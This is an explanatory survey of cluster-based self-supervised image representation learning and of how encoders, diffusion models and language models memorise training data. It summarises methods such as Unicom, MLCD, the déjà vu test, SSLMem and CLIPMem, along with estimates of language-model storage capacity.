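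Equal sizes can force bad groupings. With 900 dogs and 100 cats, two clusters of 500 must put 400 dogs in with the cats. Qian and colleagues' own method, CoKe, sets only a minimum size. It assigns each image to the cluster k with the highest value of

(similarity to centre k) + ρₖ

where ρₖ is a bonus that rises while the cluster receives less than its minimum share of images and falls, though never below zero, while it receives more. They proved that, for fixed centres, the average loss in similarity compared with the best possible assignment shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N images. CoKe performed better than MoCo-v2 although it trained on one view of each image instead of two. It clusters the embeddings of the network it is training, so this advantage did not come from another trained model.

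DINO (2021) also uses prototypes. One network learns to predict how a slowly updated copy of itself distributes another view of the same image over the prototypes. *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2024) found that controlling how images spread over the prototypes prevents total collapse but leaves many prototypes redundant. For example, if each of four prototypes must receive a quarter of the images, an encoder that distinguishes only two groups can meet this requirement by giving each group two identical prototypes. Training the prototypes to differ produced finer clusters, which helped most when the training data had many similar categories and a long tail of rare ones.

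But more varied prototypes don't always improve DINO. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) describes a method that estimates the prototypes separately from the encoder's training. This made the prototypes less redundant in both DINO and CARP, a similar method, but it also made DINO's training unstable. In one test, making the assignments to prototypes more decisive regained 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, which narrowed the gap to ordinary DINO.

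### A million clusters from 400 million images

An and colleagues avoided collapse in Unicom by clustering only once, using features from CLIP, a model that had already been trained. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it learns to match each image to its own caption among the captions of other images. It is therefore a form of instance discrimination, and it pushes an image away from the captions of similar images.

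They averaged CLIP's image and caption features for each of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, a public collection from the web, and sorted the images into a million clusters, which took about ten minutes. They then trained new vision transformers from scratch to predict the clusters. The table compares these transformers with OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP trained on the same collection, by average linear-probe accuracy on 13 datasets. It lists the networks in order of how much computation they need.

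| Network | OpenCLIP | Unicom | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 82.1% | 85.7% | 3.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% | 88.1% | 2.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.1% | 89.5% | 1.4 |

The gains varied widely across tasks. For ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 70.7% on types of aircraft, from 61.4% to 70.2% on birds and from 87.5% to 93.3% on cars. These three datasets account for 70% of the average gain. Accuracy fell slightly on food, scenes and textures.

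The results also depended on a change to the loss. At each step, Unicom compares an image with its own prototype and a random tenth of the other prototypes.

| Share of other prototypes used per step | Average accuracy, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 85.7% |
| 30% | 84.9% |
| 100% | 77.9% |

With all the prototypes in the loss, Unicom was four points worse than OpenCLIP. An and colleagues attribute this to overlapping clusters. One cluster contains close-ups of wedding flowers, and another contains wedding venues, which are usually full of flowers. The full loss pushes a picture of flowers at a venue away from one of these clusters at every step, although it would fit either. Sampling leaves out the conflicting prototype nine times in ten and still provides about 100,000 others for comparison. Clustering therefore moves the problem of same-class negatives from images to clusters,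 where random sampling can reduce it.

### How much comes from the teacher?

No one labelled images specifically for Unicom's training, but its clusters came from CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of captions. Some of the gain could come from what CLIP had already learned.

When An and colleagues clustered the images with OpenCLIP's features instead of CLIP's, ViT-B/32 reached 84.1%. As a rough division, 2.0 of the 3.6 points remained with a teacher trained on the same image collection, and the other 1.6 came from using CLIP, which had learned from different data.

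*Multi-label Cluster Discrimination for Visual Representation Learning* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) identifies Unicom's teacher as the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. That network is much larger than ViT-B/32, so it is fairer to compare it with a student of its own size. Unicom's ViT-L/14 scored 89.5%, and CLIP's scored 88.5% when Unicom's researchers tested it with the same code. The student was about one point better than its teacher, although the two were also trained on different images.

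In *ClusterFit*, Yan, Misra and colleagues (2019) ran a better controlled test. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict the hashtags of a billion social media images, used its features to cluster the same images, and trained a new ResNet-50 for equally long to predict each image's cluster. They also tried distillation, in which a new network learns from the first network's output probabilities, and combined these with the original hashtags. The table shows linear-probe accuracy, with results for 15,000 clusters in the last column.

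| Test | Teacher | Teacher trained twice as long | Distillation | Trained on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 78.0% | 78.8% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet, 9,000 classes | 32.9% | 34.1% | 29.1% | 37.1% |
| Places (scenes) | 51.2% | 51.2% | 49.9% | 52.6% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 43.9% | 45.3% | 35.9% | 49.7% |

On three of the four tests, the student beat a teacher with the same architecture and images, even when the teacher trained for as long as both networks together. Grouping must therefore add something beyond the teacher's knowledge. Yan and colleagues suggest that clustering discards detail that helps only to predict hashtags. The student's failure to beat the teacher on the fourth test supports this explanation. They had selected the hashtags to match ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the discarded detail was useful on that test.

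When at least half of the teacher's ImageNet labels were replaced with random wrong ones, a student trained on clusters of the teacher's features did better than the teacher, even on ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. With clean labels, the student did worse than the teacher. Clustering probably helps with noisy labels because a memorised wrong label mainly affects the embedding of one image, while a cluster centre averages over many.

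A better teacher still helps. In a similar experiment with videos, a larger teacher improved the student by two to three points. Repeating the procedure, using each student as the next teacher, brought little further improvement.

### What the number of clusters decides

Suppose an encoder represents each bird photograph with two numbers. The first is +2 for a water background and −2 for trees, and the second is +1 for a duck and −1 for a sparrow. All four combinations are equally common. K-means searches for the clusters that minimise the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster.

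| Grouping | Clusters | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| By species | 2 | 4 |
| By background | 2 | 1 |
| By both | 4 | 0 |

With two clusters, k-means groups the pictures by background, and training a network on those labels does not require it to represent the species. With four clusters, the labels distinguish both species and background. If the encoder had encoded species as ±2 and background as ±1, two clusters would have separated ducks from sparrows. What counts as detail therefore depends on both the teacher's features and the number of clusters.

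Real clusters show similar confusions. One of Unicom's clusters contains couples at weddings, but also a photograph of two birds. An, Yang and colleagues cluster ImageNet and show an image whose nearest clusters contain different activities in the snow. They regard these clusters as complementary labels, but a network could partly predict all of them by detecting snow.

Their method, MLCD, gives each image its eight nearest clusters as labels instead of one. If s is the similarity between an image and a prototype, the loss is

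L = ln(1 + Σ over its own clusters of e^(−s)) + ln(1 + Σ over sampled other clusters of e^s)

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million images with different numbers of clusters, all based on CLIP's features. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet's classes and on types of aircraft.

| Clusters | Images per cluster | ImageNet, one label | Aircraft, one label | ImageNet, eight labels | Aircraft, eight labels |
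|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,600 | 42.1% | 21.4% | 63.2% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 | 320 | 62.8% | 28.5% | 69.9% | 41.7% |
| 40,000 | 32 | 59.5% | 35.6% | 68.8% | 46.1% |
| 320,000 | 4 | 48.5% | 37.4% | 69.7% | 56.4% |
| 500,000 | 2.6 | 41.6% | 36.2% | 68.9% | 56.8% |

With one label per image, ImageNet accuracy was best at 4,000 clusters. With only 500, some of the 1,000 classes have to share a cluster, and with 500,000 the task is close to instance discrimination. Recognising aircraft needed many more clusters, so no single number was best for both tasks.

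The number of clusters mattered much less with eight labels per image. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed between 4,000 and 500,000 clusters, probably because two similar images in different small clusters can still share some of their other labels. But too many labels reduce accuracy. In a short training run on LAION-400M, ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.4% with one label to 75.2% with eight, then fell to 68.7% with 32.

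Automatic clusters gave worse results than the same number of human-defined classes, and better results only when they were much finer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 human-defined classes averaged 69.5% over 27 datasets, compared with 63.7% for one trained on 1,000 clusters with eight labels per image. With 320,000 clusters the average rose to 71.4%, although accuracy on ImageNet itself was still six points lower than with human labels. The clusters also benefited from what CLIP had learned from its captions.

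### Written text, parts of images and video

MLCD improved on Unicom when trained on LAION-400M. Its ViT-L/14 averaged 84.6% over 26 datasets, compared with 83.3% for Unicom, 82.3% for OpenCLIP and 83.5% for CLIP.

MLCD was worse than CLIP at tasks that involve reading. When An, Yang and colleagues connected it to a language model in place of CLIP, it did better on most tests, but accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 49.0% to 42.5%. With a language model ten times as large, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.3%. This is probably because two photographs of street signs can belong to the same cluster even if the words on them differ, so the network can predict the cluster without retaining the words.

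In *Region-based Cluster Discrimination for Visual Representation Learning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called RICE on parts of images instead of whole ones. They used an existing segmentation model to find two billion regions in 400 million images, then grouped the regions by their CLIP features into a million clusters, which served as labels. For another 400 million regions that contained writing, the labels were the words themselves, read by text-recognition software. When used in a language model, RICE scored 50 points more than CLIP on OCRBench, a reading test with a maximum score of 1,000. Since RICE had explicit labels for words, this gain is not evidence that clusters capture them.

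*OneVision-Encoder* (February 2026) extends the approach to video. Its labels come from two million image clusters and 400,000 video clusters, based on the features of MetaCLIP, another model trained on captions. Each image or clip has ten cluster labels, and images that contain writing also have word labels. The encoder can save computation by processing only the parts of a video that change most between frames, which it finds from data in the compressed video file. The table shows the accuracy of a small classifier trained on each frozen encoder, with every encoder given the same number of image patches. Diving48 is a test of recognising types of dive.

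| Encoder | Average of eight video scores | Diving48 |
|---|---|---|
| OneVision-Encoder, selected patches | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| OneVision-Encoder, whole frames | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| DINOv3 (2025 version of DINO) | 58.0% | 58.6% |
| SigLIP2 (trained with captions) | 53.1% | 50.1% |

DINOv3 performs almost as well as OneVision-Encoder when both receive whole frames, even though it doesn't use clusters from a model trained on captions. Most of OneVision-Encoder's lead over DINOv3 comes from selecting patches rather than from the training labels. When connected to a language model, the patch-selecting version of OneVision-Encoder beat SigLIP2 on nine of 16 tests and lost on the other seven, most of which used still images. The encoders were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the clusters' contribution.

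## Do self-supervised encoders memorise individual images?

Feldman's memorisation score compares how often a model gets an example's label right with and without that example in its training data. A self-supervised encoder outputs representations instead of labels, and two encoders trained on identical data will represent the same photograph with different numbers. Researchers therefore have to choose another behaviour that could reveal whether the encoder trained on a particular image. The two main measures use different behaviours, and their results do not always agree.

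### Recalling a swan from a patch of water

Random cropping can let an encoder memorise individual images. If one view of a photograph shows only water and another shows a black swan, two-view training pushes the encoder to represent the two views similarly. From many such photographs, the encoder can learn that water and waterbirds tend to appear together, which also holds for new pictures, but it could also memorise that this particular patch of water appears with a black swan.

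Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, call an association correlation if encoders trained on similar data without the photograph would probably make it too, and memorisation if they would not. Their déjà vu test has four steps:

1. Train two encoders, A and B, on parts of ImageNet that have none of the test photographs in common.
2. Take a photograph from A's training data and cut out the largest piece of background that does not overlap the labelled object.
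3. Use encoder A to represent this piece and 500,000 other images that neither encoder trained on. The 100 images with the most similar representations then vote on the object's class.
4. Repeat step 3 with encoder B, which never trained on the photograph.

Encoder B often identifies the right object, far exceeding the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing, because the background can indicate what the object is. For example, a crop that shows a basketball player suggests a basketball. Only encoder A's accuracy beyond encoder B's counts as memorisation. The déjà vu score is this difference in percentage points, measured on the 20% of photographs for which each encoder's votes agree most.

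### What the déjà vu test found

The scores depended strongly on the training method. Barlow Twins is a method similar to VICReg.

| Training method | Déjà vu score | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4% |
| Class labels | 8.9 | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1% |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7% |
| Barlow Twins and VICReg | 30.5–33.2 | 54.4–55.2% |

SimCLR and Barlow Twins gave almost equally useful features, but the memorisation score for Barlow Twins was about three times as high. Meehan and colleagues could not explain why the methods differ so much. Within a method, the settings that control how similar two views must be also had a large effect on the score but little effect on probe accuracy. Larger networks memorised more.

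Longer training made VICReg memorise much more. With 300,000 training images, its memorisation score rose from under 10 after 250 epochs to over 30 after 1,000. After 1,000 epochs, the score was about the same for datasets of 100,000 to 500,000 images.

The usual check for overfitting, which compares a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images, did not detect this memorisation. The gap between the two accuracies changed by only a few points after epoch 250, while the déjà vu score tripled. As the dataset grew, the gap shrank by more than half, but the score did not fall. This is less surprising given that the probe classifies whole photographs. The swan is already visible in them, so an encoder's ability to recall it from the water alone adds little to the probe's accuracy.

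After 1,000 epochs, only encoder A identified the object in more than 15% of the photographs it had trained on, and only encoder B did so in fewer than 5% of them. Encoder B can only have succeeded by chance, and encoder A should have succeeded by chance just as often, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

Some encoders recalled more than an image's class. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but for some background crops from photographs of European badgers, the most similar images all showed European badgers. The same happened with American badgers. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such recall can happen but not how often.

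All these scores come from the output of the projection head, which people normally discard after training. In VICReg's encoder, memorisation was close to zero, which makes the result less worrying for anyone who uses only the encoder. But SimCLR, which has a shallower head, memorised about as much in its encoder as in its head.

### Testing encoders that are already trained

The original test needs a second encoder trained on separate data, which is impractical for a published model trained on the whole dataset. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces encoder B with a simpler classifier that learns to guess the object from the background. One version is an ordinary image network trained on background crops, and the other uses only a list of what an object detector finds in the crop.

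Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied this test to the published versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, which had trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet images. These memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 images, and DINO memorised the least. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the larger training set. Meehan and colleagues had not found that more training data reduced memorisation, but their largest dataset had only 500,000 images.

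The new test and the old one gave similar totals, but neither is reliable for single photographs. Different reference models agreed only about 40% of the time on which objects could be guessed from the background, even when they had trained on the same data. If encoder A recognises the swan and encoder B doesn't, B may have failed by chance. Subtracting the cases where only B succeeds corrects the total for chance, but it can't show which photographs A memorised.

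### Comparing two views of the same image

The déjà vu test also needs labelled objects and a training method that uses crops. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, proposed a score, SSLMem, that needs neither. It relies on the fact that self-supervised training makes the representations of two views of an image more similar, and it measures how much of this similarity depends on having trained on that image:

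SSLMem(x) = E[ distance between g(x′) and g(x″) ] − E[ distance between f(x′) and f(x″) ]

Here x′ and x″ are random views of image x, f is an encoder trained with x, and g is one trained without it. The averages are over views and training runs. If two views of a photograph are on average 0.9 apart for g and 0.5 apart for f, the score is 0.4. An ordinary photograph of a car scores close to zero, because g has learned from photographs of other cars how to represent it consistently. Wang and colleagues then rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

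Training a new pair of encoders for every image would take too long, so they tested 5,000 images at once. They divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into three groups and added some test images for comparison. The table shows the average scores for a masked autoencoder.

| Images | Used to train | Average SSLMem |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 candidates | f only | 0.307 |
| 40,000 shared | f and g | −0.001 |
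| 5,000 independent | g only | −0.312 |
| 5,000 test images | neither | 0.100 |

The first three rows are as expected, but the last is odd. f and g trained on the same number of images, and neither trained on the images in that row, so the average should be near zero. Part of the score may therefore reflect general differences between the two encoders. The offset of 0.1 is also larger than the differences between training methods on CIFAR-10, where average scores ranged from 0.307 for the masked autoencoder to 0.339 for SimCLR.

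The images with the highest scores were unusual for their class, such as oddly drawn digits. Different self-supervised methods gave high scores to similar images, especially if they used the same type of network. Networks trained with labels memorised quite different images.

### Does an encoder need to memorise?

Wang and colleagues argue that memorising individual images helps self-supervised encoders generalise. In their main experiment, they trained a masked autoencoder on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorised ones, and measured how well a linear probe then performed. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of random images. This was also true when the probe classified images from CIFAR-100 or STL-10, so the memorised images had also helped with other datasets.

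A similar experiment used ImageNet for training. The segmentation score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the network marks out the objects in a scene after further training.

| Images removed | Segmentation score | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 69.9% |
| 10,000 at random | 45.1 | 68.9% |
| 10,000 most memorised | 44.8 | 68.3% |
| 20,000 at random | 44.4 | 67.6% |
| 20,000 most memorised | 43.8 | 66.5% |

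The memorised images contributed only about one point more to accuracy than random ones, and each result had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 points.

The comparison with removing random images is also flawed, because the most memorised images are unusual. Removing them takes away the only examples of some kinds of object, whereas most random images have close substitutes in the remaining data. We would expect a larger loss even if the encoder had learned only general features from the unusual images. The result fits Feldman's long-tail theory, in which rare examples are valuable, but it doesn't show that the encoder has to retain the details of each one.

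Separating the two effects requires keeping the images while reducing memorisation. Wang and colleagues did this in two ways, and accuracy fell both times. First, they added a penalty for representing two views of an image too similarly. But an encoder is useful largely because it represents different views similarly, so the penalty could reduce accuracy for that reason alone. They also trained with differential privacy, which lowered the average memorisation score from 0.307 to 0.107 and accuracy from 69% to 34%, though the added noise probably caused much of the drop in accuracy.

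However, they also found that in a long training run, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred epochs while the memorisation score kept rising. The later memorisation did not improve the features, just as VICReg's tripled déjà vu score had little to do with how well a probe performed.

The two measures can also rank the same encoders differently, so a claim that one encoder memorises more than another needs to name the measure. On CIFAR-10, the masked autoencoder had a lower SSLMem score than DINO and VICReg but a higher rate of déjà vu memorisation (27.4%, compared with 25.5% and 25.2%). A masked autoencoder reconstructs hidden patches from visible ones, so recalling a swan from the surrounding water is close to its training task. SSLMem is broader, since an image can score high because the encoder has become used to its colours or lighting, even if the encoder hasn't linked the background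 to the object.

### Images that may do more harm than good

Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, found that removing certain images from training can improve an encoder. They used an influence function, which estimates from the gradients of a single trained network how it would change if one example were left out. For each image, they estimated how leaving it out would change the similarity between its representation and that of a copy with added noise.

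The most influential images in CIFAR-100 mostly had plain white or black backgrounds. When Harilal and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins rose, whereas removing influential images lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels. Their explanation is that the encoder gives similar representations to unrelated objects on plain backgrounds, such as a bottle and a chair that are both on white. The least influential images included many near-duplicates. For BYOL, the five least influential car images in CIFAR-10 all showed the same car.

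The influence score and SSLMem probably select different images, which would explain why this seems to contradict the finding that removing memorised images does extra harm. Harilal and colleagues show that in a simple linear network, an image's influence is proportional to the squared distance that the noise moves its representation. An image therefore scores high on influence if the trained encoder represents it inconsistently, whereas it scores high on SSLMem if the trained encoder represents it consistently and an encoder that never trained on it does not. Noise may simply disrupt an image with a plain white background more than one with a busy background.

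The influence scores were almost the same in repeated training runs (correlation above 0.96), so they measure something stable. But influence function estimates can differ considerably from the effect of retraining a deep network without the example, and the experiments used only one small network and two sets of small images. The results are better evidence that some unusual images are bad training data than that memorising is harmful.

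### Captions that recall more than they mention

CLIP trains on images paired with captions, and a caption rarely lists everything in the picture. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses this to adapt the déjà vu test. Suppose a training photograph with the caption "a sunny afternoon" shows a dog, a kite and a bicycle. The test uses a CLIP model to find the public images that best match the caption, then counts how many of the photograph's objects appear in them. If a model trained on the photograph finds more of these objects than a model trained on other data, it has memorised something about the photograph and its caption.

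Their main measure is the share of training pairs for which the trained model's matches are more precise, minus the share for which the other model's matches are more precise. Without memorisation it would be zero. For models trained for 200 epochs on 10 million pairs from the web, it was 9.1%. Memorisation fell as the training set grew from one million to 50 million pairs. But when Jayaraman and colleagues looked at single pairs for the model trained on 10 million, they found that it still memorised a few very strongly. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied their one-model test to a published CLIP model trained on 15 million pairs and found a similar gap of about 7%.

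Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, adapted SSLMem instead. For each pair, they calculate

alignment = similarity of the image and its caption − average similarity of the image and unrelated captions − average similarity of unrelated images and the caption

The memorisation score, CLIPMem, is the alignment between an image and its caption in a model trained with that pair, minus their alignment in a model trained without it. CLIP was trained on COCO, a set of photographs with five captions each, after the captions of 500 of the 5,000 tested pairs were shuffled. The shuffled pairs averaged 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the correct ones.

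They then removed the most memorised pairs and trained again. Removing up to about 100 pairs raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet sharply. Accuracy fell as they removed more, and between 400 and 800 pairs it dropped below the accuracy after removing random pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first pairs removed mostly have wrong captions, while later ones are correct but unusual. With 75,000 pairs from another collection, accuracy dropped below the random-removal level later, between 1,600 and 3,200 pairs. The best number to remove therefore depends on how many captions are wrong.

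### Memorising less without losing accuracy

For image-text models, several methods reduce memorisation with little or no loss of accuracy. Jayaraman and colleagues hid a random 30% of each caption's tokens during training, which cut their measure of memorisation from 9.1% to 3.4%. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images by comparing them with class names fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. Stronger weight decay raised accuracy and lowered memorisation, but left much more memorisation than hiding tokens did.

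Wang and colleagues varied the captions and images instead of hiding words. They used each photograph's five COCO captions in turn and, in some runs, replaced the photograph with artificial variations of it.

| Training data for each example | CLIPMem | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One image, one caption | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five generated images, one caption | 0.424 | 64.6% |
| One image, five captions | 0.423 | 64.9% |
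| Five generated images, five captions | 0.417 | 64.8% |

Accuracy improved by up to 1.8 points, but memorisation fell by at most 5%. The better features probably come mainly from the more varied training data. Captions written by a language model worked about as well as human ones. Adding a little noise to the caption representations also improved accuracy and reduced memorisation.

Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, extended the score to models that also learn from sound and video. The most memorised examples had unrelated parts, such as a video whose caption and soundtrack described something else. During training, Wang and colleagues identified the most memorised examples and added noise only to those. In other runs, they trained the finished model further without these examples. Memorisation fell by up to 20%, while performance rose by up to 8% on retrieval and 10%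 on classification from class names.

Adding noise keeps the unusual examples in the training data, which avoids the main problem with the removal experiments. The improvement suggests that a model can learn from such examples while retaining less of their detail. However, adding noise is also a form of augmentation, which can improve a model whether or not it reduces memorisation. Examples with mismatched parts also resemble wrongly labelled examples more than they resemble lone penguins. It is unclear whether an encoder trained on images alone could forget the details of its rare examples and still recognise similar ones.

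## When do generative models copy their training data?

A generative model, unlike an image encoder, outputs images or text that we can compare directly with its training data. Some outputs are near-exact copies of training examples, but most are new. The new ones are harder to explain, because the most common kind of image generator would produce nothing but copies if its training succeeded perfectly.

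### Learning to remove noise

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise of strength σ to a photograph x to give a noisy version y. A network called the denoiser learns to recover x from y. The loss is the average squared difference between the denoiser's output and x. Training covers many noise levels, from barely visible to strong enough to hide the photograph.

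Many photographs could have produced the same noisy version y, so the output with the lowest expected loss is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* why such a denoiser can generate images. This average minus y, divided by σ², is called the score, and it gives the direction in which the probability of y increases fastest. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it towards the denoiser's output while lowering σ, until no noise is left.

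### Why a perfect denoiser copies

Training uses a finite set of n images, not all possible photographs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, give the denoiser that exactly minimises the loss on such a set:

D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

A denoiser that minimises its training error outputs an average of the training images, weighted towards those closest to the noisy input y. At low noise levels, the closest image gets almost all the weight, so the denoiser reproduces that image almost exactly.

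If the training data are two points on a line, −1 and +1, the formula simplifies to D(y) = tanh(y/σ²), an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1 that gets steeper as σ falls. The table shows the path of one generated point that starts at 0.6. Each step except the last halves the noise and moves the point halfway to the denoiser's output. The last step removes all the remaining noise.

| Noise level σ | Current point | Denoiser's output | Next point |
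|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.125 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every positive starting point ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. With a million training photographs, a perfect denoiser likewise always produces one of those photographs. A model can generate something new only if its denoiser is imperfect.

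For example, a network that could represent only straight lines would learn D(y) = y/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.5, its average squared error on the two training points is 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the perfect denoiser. But it generates new values, spread in a bell curve with roughly the same mean and variance as the training points. This is the right distribution if the source produces a bell curve, but almost every generated value is wrong if the source only ever produces −1 and +1. So a worse fit to the training data makes new outputs possible, but they are good only if the network's limitations suit the source.

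### Different photographs, the same new faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether real networks fall short in a useful way. They trained pairs of denoisers on photographs of faces, with no photographs shared between the two training sets in each pair. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise.

| Images in each training set | What the two networks generated |
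|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-exact copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image, with some distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Almost the same new face from both networks |

With 100,000 training images, the networks also removed noise from new photographs as accurately as from training photographs. The agreement between networks is stronger evidence of generalisation than these equal errors, because networks with no training images in common can't agree by copying. By contrast, the networks that Attri and Guth trained on one shared set of random labels disagreed about new images.

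Two networks with the same architecture can share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the new faces are realistic. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore studied how the denoisers work, and found that a denoiser in effect splits each image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, then keeps the strong patterns and shrinks the weak ones. If we knew a pattern's true strength a, the best factor to multiply its noisy strength by would be a²/(a² + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At σ = 1, this keeps 90% of a pattern with strength 3 but only 20% of one with strength 0.5.

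Both this method and the networks were close to the best possible on artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth borders. On other artificial images, where different patterns would have been better, the networks still partly used wave-like patterns and did worse. The networks' limitations suit photographs but not every kind of data.

### New images first, copies later

A network that can copy its training images may still generate new ones if training stops early enough. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained denoisers with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

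Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the dataset size. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per image in the dataset. The table applies these two figures to three dataset sizes.

| Training images | Steps until new images are good | Steps until copies appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 100,000 | 9 million |

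Each step used a batch of at most 512 images, so for these datasets each image came up about 150,000 times before copying began. When Bonnaire and colleagues instead used the whole dataset at every step, each image came up once per step, but the delay before copying still grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. The network therefore needed more repetitions of each image when the dataset was larger, which rules out the explanation that it copies an image after a fixed number of repetitions.

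They explain the delay by the shape of the perfect denoiser. At low noise, its curve for two training points jumps almost suddenly from −1 to +1, and more training images add more jumps. Gradient descent learns smooth functions much faster than jagged ones, so the network first learns a smooth curve, which is close to the best denoiser for the source as a whole, and adds the jumps later. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two stages mathematically for a simpler network with a fixed random first layer.

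Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both the training time needed to generate good images and the training time before copying began. The training loss fell below the test loss some time before copies appeared, which could serve as a warning. If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent all the jumps and never copies, however long it trains.

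These experiments used plain gradient descent, while most diffusion models train with a faster method called Adam. On artificial data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per image therefore applies only to the set-up used in these experiments.

### How copied images look inside the network

A network represents copied images differently from the new images it generates. Zhang and colleagues analysed a denoiser with one hidden layer. If it has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are different enough, it can store a scaled copy of each image in the weights of a separate unit. A noisy version of a training image then strongly activates the unit that stores that image and hardly affects the others, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call a spiky representation.

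If there are far more images than units, the network can't store them this way. It can instead use several units to record the main ways a group of similar images varies. Each image then activates many units moderately, which gives a balanced representation. If a dataset contains many duplicates of one image, the network can use one unit for that image and balanced representations for the rest.

The proofs show that these solutions exist, but not that training will find them. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network on five faces, its weights looked like the five photographs. With 10,000 faces, the weights reflected general variation. Larger diffusion models showed the same difference in their representations. To detect memorised images, Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly an image activates a layer. The table shows the share of memorised images that each test detected when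 1% of new images were wrongly flagged as memorised.

| Model | Uneven activation | Earlier test that also needs no text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| Diffusion transformer (ImageNet) | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM (CIFAR-10) | 98.4% | 1.3% |

These tests used equal numbers of memorised and new images. If only one in 1,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion were a copy, 100,000 images would include 100 copies. The new test would find about 96 of them, but it would also flag about 1,000 new images.

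### How much can a language model store?

A language model would also reach its lowest training loss by predicting its training text perfectly, but how close it can come depends on how much it can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this with random strings, which contain no patterns that could help predict a new string. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possible ones, so recording it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions reduce this to 100 bits, the model must have stored 604 bits about the string.

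They trained models on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of stored bits stopped rising. This maximum, the model's capacity, was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters can therefore hold about 5,100 such strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored no additional data. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of about 3.6.

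Other researchers found lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts, each linking two entities by a relation, like "Paris, capital of, France". *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random sequences of zeros and ones, some of which appeared far more often than others. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model.

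| Study | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0–2.2 for larger datasets |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings of tokens | At least 2.0 for one model |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random zeros and ones | 0.5–1 |

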